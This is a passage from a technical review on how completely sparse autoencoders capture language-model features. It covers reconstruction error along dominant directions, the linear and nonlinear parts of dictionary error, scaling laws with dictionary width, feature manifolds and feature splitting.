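Delisle and Tan propose a fix they call a bypass. They subtract the dominant component from each activation, train the dictionary on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this lowered the FVU outside the dominant direction from 0.330 to 0.218. It also cut the damage to predictions, measured as added loss, by 44 percent, from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other models, the FVU outside the dominant direction fell by only 1 to 5 percent, and the added loss by 1 to 11 percent. The bypass stores one extra number per token, but when Delisle and Tan removed one latent to compensate, most of the improvement remained in the four models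 they checked.

The fix makes the missing variance visible but recovers little of it. Afterwards, 11 to 28 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction was still unexplained.

Published dictionaries have the same problem to very different degrees. For the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, FVU is typically 2 to 5 percent higher outside the dominant direction than in total. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the total. The ratio between the two also depends on preprocessing. For a GPT-2 dictionary from OpenAI, it is 10.9 in the original activations but 1.03 in the normalized ones that the dictionary reads. The gap is largest for Qwen Scope, whose developers removed activations of extreme length before training. On one layer of Qwen3-8B, with all tokens included, a Qwen Scope dictionary had a total FVU of 0.15 but an FVU of 15.7 outside the dominant direction, far worse than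 always guessing the average. With the longest 0.8 percent of activations left out, both figures were about 0.28.

All these measurements come from the residual stream, where a massive value persists because each later block only adds to the stream. An MLP layer's output contains only what that layer writes, so many MLP outputs in the middle of a model may have no dominant direction of this kind. The early layers that write the massive values do have one. Delisle and Tan deleted the dominant component from the outputs of the MLP layers that contribute most to it. Deleting it from the second MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91, and deleting it from the fourth MLP layer of Qwen-2.5-7B raised the loss from 2.58 to 10.11. Deleting a random direction had almost no effect. In GPT-2, deleting the dominant component from either of the two layers tested did no harm.

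A dictionary or transcoder for the output of one of those early Llama or Qwen layers could therefore reach a very low FVU mostly by reproducing a single component. Dictionaries for hidden activations may have the same problem, because a few neurons can produce the extreme values. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, redirecting the activity of 50 MLP neurons to an extra token cut the dominant direction's share of the residual stream's variance from 96 to 4 percent.

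The formula for splitting FVU holds at any site, so researchers can check an MLP dictionary by computing $w$ first. Without that check, it is hard to interpret a figure like the FVU of at most 0.011 that Mazur and colleagues reported for the text layers of FLUX.

### Error that a linear map can predict

Removing one dominant direction shows how much variance is missing elsewhere, but not what it consists of. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors themselves, using published residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activations from the Pile. They kept only tokens after position 200 in each text, which excludes the massive activations at the start, so these distort the results much less, though probably still somewhat. At a neighboring layer of Gemma 2 9B, Delisle and Tan found that the total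 FVU of Gemma Scope dictionaries still understates the error outside the dominant direction by about a third.

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error vector a linear map can predict from the original activation. They fitted a matrix $B$ and a constant vector $c$ on 150,000 of the activations to minimize

$$\sum_j \|B v_j + c - e_j\|_2^2,$$

and tested the prediction on the rest. The linear error is the prediction, $Bv + c$, and the nonlinear error is what remains, $e - (Bv + c)$.

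A missing feature is one reason why a linear map might predict the error. Suppose the dictionary is perfect except that it lacks a feature whose direction $d$ is perpendicular to all the others. The error on each token is then the activation's component along $d$,

$$e = (d \cdot v)\,d,$$

which is a linear function of $v$. The regression would find it exactly, and there would be no nonlinear error.

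For real dictionaries, the linear map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, typically about half. A separate regression predicted the squared length of the error vector much better, explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variance. Tokens with a large error in a narrow dictionary usually had a large error in a wider one too.

As dictionaries grew wider, the total error fell, and so did the share of it that the linear map predicted. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the two trends roughly canceled, so nonlinear error stayed about the same. For example, a dictionary with an FVU of 0.30, half of it linear, has a nonlinear FVU of 0.15. If a wider one has an FVU of 0.20, a quarter of it linear, its nonlinear FVU is again 0.15, so the extra latents have removed only linear error. In other layers, nonlinear error shrank somewhat with width, although too few dictionaries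 were available there to be sure.

This pattern matters more for completeness than the average split does because, if it continued, widening a dictionary would eventually remove most of the linear error but leave the nonlinear error unchanged. The pattern also fits an earlier result from Gao and colleagues, who needed a constant term to describe how error falls with width.

A plausible reason that nonlinear error stays constant as dictionaries grow is that these comparisons hold L0 fixed. Suppose 100 features are active on a token and the dictionary has a latent for each, but only 60 latents may be active at once. The reconstruction then omits the 40 weakest features, which vary from token to token, so no fixed matrix can predict the error well. Adding latents wouldn't reduce this error, but raising L0 would. Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear error falls as L0 rises, which is consistent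 with this explanation.

If the linear part consists largely of features not yet learned, it should also shrink when a dictionary has fewer kinds of text to cover. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested this by training dictionaries on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, again using the residual stream of Gemma 2, at layer 20. Their dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width and left less linear error.

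O'Neill and colleagues provide good evidence that broad dictionaries leave out features that narrower training can recover. They go too far in concluding that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, because a substantial nonlinear error remained and may contain features too. Most of their data also consisted of exam questions in a uniform format, which are probably easier to reconstruct than medical text in general.

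### Do the two parts really differ?

Any error vector splits into a part that a linear map predicts and a part it doesn't, so the split alone doesn't show that the parts have different causes. Engels and colleagues ran three tests to see whether they do.

They first tried to predict the squared length of each part from the activation with another linear regression. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, its squared length should be fairly easy to predict this way. Across 329 dictionaries, the regression predicted the linear error's squared length notably better than the nonlinear error's. However, this comparison favors the linear error, which is a linear function of the activation by construction.

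They also took one Gemma Scope dictionary whose error was split about equally between the linear and nonlinear parts, and trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part. The new dictionaries left 54 percent of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59 percent for the nonlinear part. The latents for the nonlinear part were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable, judged by how well a language model could use written explanations to predict when they would activate. These differences are in the expected direction but small. Sparse latents still explained 41 percent of the variance in the supposedly unlearnable nonlinear part, so at least some of it may consist of features.

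Finally, they added each part back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost prediction quality returned. Both parts restored it roughly in proportion to their size. This is evidence of a similarity between them. It also suggests that the nonlinear error isn't only noise that the model ignores, because adding back such noise wouldn't improve the predictions.

The same analysis could be run on an MLP layer. For a dictionary that reconstructs the layer's output $y$, the regression would predict the error from $y$. For a transcoder, it would predict the error in $y$ from the input $x$. The linear part of the error would then mean something different, because an MLP layer may compute part of its output almost linearly, and a transcoder with a sparse budget can miss that part without missing any particular feature. A skip connection like Paulo and Belrose's can absorb this part of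 the error.

### Missing features, dense structure, noise or a weak encoder

Simple constructed cases show how error from different causes would divide between the two parts. In each case below, the dictionary has only the stated fault.

| Cause of the error | Share of the error that a linear map predicts |
|---|---|
| The dictionary lacks a feature perpendicular to all the others | 100% |
| Every reconstruction is 10 percent too short | 100% |
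| The dictionary lacks one of three features at 120 degrees in two dimensions | 67% |
| A latent stays off when its feature is below half of its maximum strength | 20% |
| Noise makes up 10 percent of the variance in every direction | 10% |
| Twelve latents cover a circle, with one active at a time | 2% |

The third row comes from superposition. The three features are independent and equally variable, and the dictionary gets two of them exactly right, so the entire error is the missing third feature. A third of that error still counts as nonlinear, because the linear map can't separate the missing feature from the two that overlap with it. If $n$ equally variable features are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, a linear map predicts only $d/n$ of the error from one missing feature, or 10 percent when there are ten times as many features as dimensions.

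So the nonlinear part could contain many missing features. The best evidence against this as the main explanation is that wider dictionaries, which should learn some of those features, hardly reduce the nonlinear error in the middle layers of the Gemma models. This evidence is weaker for features so rare that even the widest dictionaries tested have not begun to learn them.

Linear error need not come from missing features. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the activations, as in the second row of the table. If this shrinkage explained all the linear error, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5, so shrinkage explains at most part of the linear error.

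Some structure in the activations may not suit a sparse list at all. The last row of the table illustrates this with a quantity that the model represents as a position on a circle. Engels and others had earlier found circular representations in two language models. Twelve latents spaced evenly around a circle, with only the nearest one active, leave 2.3 percent of the variance unexplained. Almost all of that error is nonlinear, because it changes direction many times during one trip around the circle. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. But the dictionary then has 24 entries for what might be one two-dimensional feature, so its lower FVU would not make the list of features more accurate. Information present on every token causes a different problem, because it permanently takes up some of the limited number of active latents.

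If some of the unexplained variance is noise, a dictionary doesn't need to capture it to be complete. Gao and colleagues speculated that part of the activation might have denser structure than sparse latents can express, such as Gaussian noise. If 10 percent of the variance were noise that the model doesn't use, a dictionary could contain every feature and still have an FVU of 0.1. An FVU below 0.1 would then mean that the dictionary had begun to reproduce noise. Adding the nonlinear error back improves predictions, so irrelevant noise can't account for all of the unexplained variance, but it could account for part of it.

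Alternatively, the dictionary may contain the right directions but assign them the wrong strengths. The table's fourth row shows this for a feature whose strength is spread evenly between zero and its maximum. Engels and colleagues tested this by replacing the one-step encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search for a better combination of the same directions with the same number active. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, but nonlinear FVU barely changed. A better encoder therefore seems to remove mostly linear error, such as shrinkage. A greedy search can still choose a poor combination when directions overlap, so the test doesn't completely rule out the encoder as a source of nonlinear error.

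A dictionary can also add something to the reconstruction that was not in the activation, for example by activating a latent whose feature is absent. The abstract of the journal version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the term "introduced error" for error of this type. It would raise FVU even though no feature is missing.

Some evidence suggests that the nonlinear error has structure that comes from the model. Engels and colleagues used reconstructions from dictionaries for earlier parts of the network, including the output of the preceding MLP layer, to predict between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear error of a residual-stream dictionary. Dictionaries at different sites evidently miss somewhat different things, so an MLP dictionary may capture part of what a residual-stream dictionary leaves out. Most of the nonlinear error is still unexplained, and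 it probably has several causes.

### Do dictionary errors do unusual damage?

An error matters more if it is in a direction the model is sensitive to. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's residual stream with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured the change in the next-token probabilities by KL divergence. He repeated the test with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, so shrinkage was not the cause.

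If the comparison was fair, dictionaries were systematically losing something the model relies on, and lowering the FVU might not fix it. The same comparison on the outputs of attention layers gave a ratio of only 0.9 to 1.7. An MLP layer's output, like an attention layer's, is only one part of the residual stream, so the residual-stream ratios probably don't carry over to it either.

The random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose only 256 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions affect the model's output, and the damage is proportional to the squared size of the error in those dimensions. Two thirds of a random error's squared length would then lie in dimensions where it has no effect. A dictionary's error would probably lie mostly in the dimensions where activations vary. If it lay entirely in the 256 that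 affect the output, it would do three times as much damage as a random error of the same length, even if it were otherwise random.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, moved activations in an early layer of GPT-2 in different directions and measured the effect on the model's output. Fully random directions had much less effect than random directions with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Moving toward another real activation had the most effect. The paper did not test dictionary errors, but its results suggested that Gurnee had used too weak a baseline.

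The earlier comparison also had a flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Its baseline was the step from an activation $v$ to another activation $v'$. This step, $v' - v$, removes the original activation as well as adding the new one. Removing the original activation does more damage than adding something unrelated, so the baseline is too harsh. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations, $v' - v''$, drawn either from real text or from a random distribution with the same covariance. Heimersheim later wrote that he was less confident in the earlier result about sensitive directions.

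Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the original result for fully random errors, but most of the gap disappeared with the new baseline, whose random errors generally did about as much damage as dictionary errors. At layer 6, which they studied most closely, the damage was nearly equal for dictionaries with a range of L0 values. The match varied considerably between layers, and they relied mainly on averages over tokens. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which slightly overstates these results. Still, there is no longer good evidence that dictionary errors are unusually harmful in general.

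If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of real features, some added and some removed. A dictionary's error does about as much damage as a mixture of this kind of the same size. We would expect this if the error contained an ordinary sample of the model's features, although other kinds of error could do as much damage.

End-to-end dictionaries are trained to preserve the model's predictions as well as, or instead of, its activations. They tend to have large reconstruction errors that do little damage to the predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the direction of such an error, the predictions changed little up to a distance of about 50, and then changed rapidly. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. End-to-end training apparently places the error where it has little effect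 on the predictions.

Even reconstruction errors that are no more harmful than usual can contain something essential to a particular task. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* describes an experiment on a circuit, a set of connected components that together perform a task. The circuit, from Gemma 2 2B, made a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are". It consisted of dictionary latents and the dictionaries' reconstruction errors. Removing the errors of the residual-stream dictionaries completely destroyed the model's performance on the task.

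This could be because the errors contain information about the subject that no latent captures, or because the bare reconstructions are so unlike normal activations that later layers stop working properly. In a follow-up discussion, one of the researchers reported that inserting errors from another prompt made the alternative verb form more likely. Generic damage should not favor that form in particular, so the errors probably contain some of the information needed for the task.

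## Does a wider dictionary come closer to finding every feature?

A dictionary may miss features because it is too narrow. Researchers have widened dictionaries from a few thousand latents to tens of millions, and reconstruction has kept improving. Whether wider dictionaries also come closer to capturing every feature depends on where the remaining error comes from and what the extra latents represent.

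### Error falls toward a constant

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many widths on GPT-4's residual stream and fitted a formula to the results. With $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each token,

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n,k) \approx A(k)\,n^{-a(k)} + B(k).$$

The first term falls as a power of width. The second, $B(k)$, is a constant that width does not remove. For $k = 32$, their coefficients give

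$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20.$$

| Latents | Part that falls with width | Constant | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents. Only a larger $k$ lowers the constant, and not by much. It is still 0.17 at $k = 256$.

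Taken literally, the constant means that a dictionary with 32 active latents leaves at least a fifth of the variance unexplained at any width. It does not mean that a fifth of the features are always missing, because an ordinary feature with its own direction adds to the error only until the dictionary is wide enough to include it. That error belongs to the first term. The constant must come from error that extra latents barely reduce, like the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found. A dictionary could therefore include every feature and still have an FVU of 0.20. It could also get close to 0.20 while missing many rare features, because these contribute little variance.

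The constant can't hold at every width, though. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible direction and reconstruct any activation perfectly with one active latent. They therefore expected no constant, but added one because the formula fit much worse without it. The infinitely wide dictionary's list of latents would be useless, despite the perfect reconstruction.

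Suspected noise in the activations could explain the constant part of the error. On pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, error fell as dictionary width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2's activations. At those rates, halving the error takes more than 30 million times as many latents on the noise and about 14 times as many on GPT-2's activations. The error from noise would therefore look nearly constant over any range of widths that researchers can test.

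Extrapolating the formula far beyond 16 million latents is risky. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train even their 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence. They found that the number of training tokens a dictionary needs grew only as $n^{0.65}$. At that rate, a dictionary 1,000 times wider would train each latent on about an eleventh as many examples. That trend can't continue indefinitely, since latents can't learn from almost no examples. The coefficients also come from a single layer of one model, and Gao and colleagues found that error falls more slowly with width in larger models.

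The rate also varies between layers. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 residual-stream dictionaries from Gemma Scope, covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Extra width helped least in the middle and final layers. They could estimate a constant term at only six layers, because most layers had dictionaries of just two widths, and two points aren't enough to distinguish a constant from a slow decline.

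To look for a cause, Zaher and colleagues trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature they controlled. The dictionaries reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. On curved surfaces, dimension mostly determined how fast error fell with width, and curvature best predicted the error that remained at the largest width, 4,096 latents. Curved features are therefore a plausible source of the apparent constant, although Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the remaining error would vanish at unlimited width.

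There is less evidence from MLP layers, but it points the same way. In Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues reported that training loss kept falling as they widened dictionaries to several million latents, both on MLP activations and on the residual stream. In a four-layer model, a dictionary of 131,072 latents had a normalized squared error of 0.18 on an MLP layer with an L0 of 26, and 0.16 on the residual stream with an L0 of 33, so the two were about equally hard to reconstruct. But falling loss doesn't show whether the loss approaches a constant above zero, and they also warn that the link between loss and useful latents may not hold at large widths.

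### Latents for London boroughs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) checked whether dictionaries had latents for particular concepts, which reconstruction error doesn't show. They trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept.

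Claude 3 Sonnet could name all 32 London boroughs, and dozens of streets in many of them. The 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs, leaving roughly 13 without one.

This test could have missed a borough's latent that was only the sixth most active or that Claude explained badly. It could also have counted too many latents, because the raters accepted fairly broad ones. For example, a latent for mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would just barely have counted as a latent for Feynman.

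A missing latent may not mean that the dictionary is incomplete. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If the model represents some boroughs as combinations of this kind, it could know them without a separate feature for each at this layer, and a dictionary without latents for them may lack nothing.

Width clearly matters, however. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text resembling the training data. In every category, the wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent at a frequency slightly below

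$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}.$$

About 65 percent of the latents in the widest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones. Its threshold was therefore a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

Training compute grows faster than the dictionary's width. If a latent needs a fixed number of examples to learn from, finding concepts ten times rarer takes ten times as many latents and ten times as much text. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises a hundredfold. Narrower training data reduces the compute needed to find rare concepts in a given field, because a medical term, for example, is much more common in medical text than in text generally. This probably helps explain why O'Neill and colleagues'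 medical dictionaries did better than general ones of the same width.

### Features too rare to find

Chris Olah used a similar example to estimate how many features might be missing, in a note in the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Anthropic had a dictionary with 13 million working latents, including some for neighborhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also provide information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah reasoned that if each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, there should be at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. The model might also have features for individual pieces of memorized text, which would be numerous and extremely rare.

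Olah compared these rare features to dark matter, which astronomers can't observe directly but can detect through its effects. He suggested they could be the vast majority of all features and that, without large gains in efficiency, it may be effectively impossible to find those below some frequency. He also considered them less important because they are uncommon. That is reasonable when measuring average prediction quality, but not when auditing a model for rare behavior.

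The estimate assumes that the model has a separate feature for each place it knows. But the model is even more likely to represent a coffee shop than a borough as a combination of broader features, such as its neighborhood, type of business and the words in its name. So a hundredfold shortfall is possible, but the model's knowledge of coffee shops is weak evidence for it.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also treats the true number of features as unknown and probably very large. It predicts that as dictionaries trained on the same data get wider, the set of latents that reappear in every larger dictionary will grow. This would suggest that width adds to a stable list of features, but it would not show how many features are still missing.

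### Dividing latents among features

The extra latents in a wider dictionary might not go to new features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model training as dividing $N$ latents among the features in the data. They adapted the model from Ari Brill's earlier work on how neural networks divide their capacity.

Suppose feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and gets $n_i$ latents. Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss on that feature when it is active, including the sparsity penalty. Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The losses then add up, and the best dictionary minimizes

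$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

Superposition violates the second assumption, which Michaud and colleagues accept to keep the problem solvable.

In the simplest case, each feature has one direction and is either off or on at strength 1. A feature with no latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it is active. With one latent, the dictionary reconstructs the feature perfectly, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ remains. A second latent for the same feature would not reduce the loss further. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, giving it a latent lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best dictionary of $N$ latents has one for each of the $N$ most common features.

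If feature frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss from the features still missing falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. This reproduces a power law with width and fits the finding that wider dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts. The argument doesn't depend on which part of the model the dictionary is trained on, so it should also apply to an MLP layer. One MLP layer probably handles fewer features than the residual stream, so a dictionary of a given width might cover a larger share of them.

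The result changes if features are curved surfaces, which the literature calls feature manifolds. A circle is a simple example: the more latents cover it, the smaller the loss. Suppose the loss on every feature falls as $L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more latent must reduce the total loss equally wherever it goes, so $\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-\beta-1}$ is the same for every feature. This gives

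$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the number of features found still grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, $\gamma$ is above 1. The sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ over all features is then finite, so the commonest feature keeps a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary gets. The last feature found is the one that gets about one latent. Its rank $D$ satisfies $N D^{-\gamma} \approx 1$, up to a constant, and therefore

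$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is $1.1/1.5$, or about 0.73.

| Latents | Features found, one direction each | Features found, curved surfaces (up to a constant) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 860 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 25,000 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 740,000 |

Calculating the constant makes the second case look worse. A dictionary with a million latents uses about 300,000 of them on the most common feature alone, and it finds only about 10,000 features.

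A single curved feature can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which the most common feature was a curved surface and every other feature was a single direction. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so about 97 percent of its latents went to the curved feature. The formula gives a similar number. With $\beta = 0.1$, the hundred-millionth latent on the curved feature reduces the loss by $0.1 \times (10^8)^{-1.1}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, and a latent for a new feature reduces it by more only if that feature's rank is below about 3.4 million.

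A smooth scaling law can't show whether a wider dictionary keeps finding features at a steady rate or its latents pile up. Loss follows a power law in both cases, falling as $N^{-\alpha}$ in the first and $N^{-\beta}$ in the second.

The frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured is a little more informative. In this model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ if latents don't pile up and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ if they do. The measured threshold fell roughly twelvefold as the number of live latents rose from about 1 million to 12 million. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no piling up, it should have fallen about fortyfold. With piling up and $\beta = 0.1$, it should have fallen about fifteenfold, which is much closer. But an $\alpha$ near zero would fit just as well, and latents would then not pile up.

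### Do latents pile up in real models?

The shape of real features determines which case applies. Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial surfaces to measure $\beta$. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of only about 0.05. If common features in language models have similar shapes, a dictionary could use an enormous number of latents to represent them.

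But when points could lie at any distance between 0.5 and 2 from the center, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each positive and negative direction. An eight-dimensional feature would then need only about 16 latents, leaving the rest free for other features. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against latents piling up on one feature, because real features probably do vary in strength. Anthropic's July issue gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If a representation is linear, making a feature more intense should scale its vector, so every point on the surface extends into a ray.

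The encoder probably explains why the piling up stops when a feature's strength varies. Suppose a ReLU latent responds to directions within 30 degrees of its own when a feature has strength 1. Its threshold is then $\cos 30^\circ \approx 0.87$. At strength 2 the same latent responds within 64 degrees, and at strength 0.5 it never responds, so a narrow latent works at only one strength. A TopK dictionary has no fixed threshold, and scaling the input doesn't change which latents are strongest. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, so their counter-evidence may not apply to TopK.

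The value of $\alpha$ is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they activate and found that frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other. They infer an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, if each latent matches one feature. However, in their model frequency falls as rank to the power $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would put $\alpha$ below zero, where latents don't pile up. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models' own loss falls with size, gives 0.07 to 0.34. The $\alpha$ of 0.5 in the example above may therefore be too high.

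A more direct check is to look for latents crowded together. For example, 24 latents spaced evenly around a circle are 15 degrees apart, so neighbors have a cosine similarity of 0.97. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found few latents with neighbors that close. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 such latents, but in the one they examined, all of them were dead. This is good evidence that latents don't pile up heavily on circles and other low-dimensional surfaces. The evidence is weaker for high-dimensional surfaces, where many latents can fit without being close together. For instance, 10,000 random directions in eight dimensions are typically about 20 degrees from their nearest neighbors.

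Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found some redundancy when they studied a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They looked at concepts such as colors, temperatures, years and days of the week in the model's residual stream. Moving an activation smoothly from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model does seem to use the surfaces. They then trained dictionaries of five designs, including TopK, and added latents one at a time to see how many it took to reconstruct each surface.

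The reconstructions kept improving as latents were added, well past the number of dimensions each surface occupies. Many latents covered overlapping regions. In most dictionaries, some of the latents for calendar years responded to the last digit, activating every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. Real dictionaries therefore use more latents on curved features than strictly necessary, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

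Dilution may not be the runaway growth that Michaud and colleagues simulated. Bhalla and colleagues didn't measure how many rare features the redundant latents displaced, and their widest dictionaries were only twice as wide as their narrowest. It is still unclear whether the number of latents on a surface levels off or keeps growing as the dictionary gets wider.

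## Is there one complete set of features to find?

Dictionaries trained on the same activations learn different features depending on their width and even their random seed. There may therefore be no definite list of features against which to count the ones a dictionary has found.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same MLP activations. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text (an encoding of arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols), the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They called this pattern feature splitting.

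Of the three latents, one responds mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The split between letters and digits, at least, seems to follow a distinction the model makes in its predictions. After a token made of digits, the model predicts something other than a digit, because its tokenizer would have merged adjacent digits into one token.

Splitting also explains some latents that look strange in a narrow dictionary. One seemed to fire on every word beginning with the token "P". This was strange because the model could predict what follows a single token without using its MLP layer. In wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the output.

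"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealized set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A narrower dictionary would represent the same features with fewer, less specific latents. If so, choosing the right number of latents matters less than it seems, because dictionaries of different widths describe the same features at different levels of detail. Latents can merge as well as split from one width to the next, so these levels don't form a neat tree.

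The conjecture works only if the extra latents go to real distinctions, and the training loss can reward other uses. Take a token with two features, "blue" and "square", on perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, each at strength 1. A dictionary can reconstruct the activation perfectly in two ways:

$$d_1 + d_2 \;=\; \sqrt2\cdot\frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Representing a blue square with two latents, one for "blue" and one for "square", gives a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" latent gives a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The penalty is lower for the combined latent even if color and shape vary independently and the model does nothing specific to blue squares. With three colors and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents can have one for each property, but a dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, which halves the L0.

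Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case. On one distribution of activations, 1,000 randomly constructed latents have a lower total loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best two-latent dictionary. So splitting alone does not show that a wider dictionary has found more features.

### Inserting latents from a wider dictionary

The colored shapes come from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). To test whether any dictionary width gives such a set, they trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents between them. They also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

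Their first method, stitching, adds a latent from a wide dictionary to a narrow one. Let $e$ be the narrow dictionary's error on a token, $d$ the added latent's direction (of length 1) and $f$ its activation. Leaving the biases aside, the squared error changes by

$$\|e - f d\|_2^2 - \|e\|_2^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(e\cdot d).$$

Adding the new latent lowers the error on that token only if $e \cdot d$ is more than half of $f$, meaning the narrow dictionary was missing more than half of what the latent supplies. If the narrow dictionary already has a near copy of the latent, the reconstruction includes nearly the same contribution twice and the error rises.

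*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier report on the same work by Bussmann and Leask, gives the results of adding each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one. They called a latent novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was at most 0.7.

| Latents from the wider dictionary | Number | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
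| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to an existing latent | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents cut the error by almost 10 percent. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the narrow dictionary, a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", has a similarity of only 0.35. On tokens where the "make sure" latent was active, the narrow dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the wider dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

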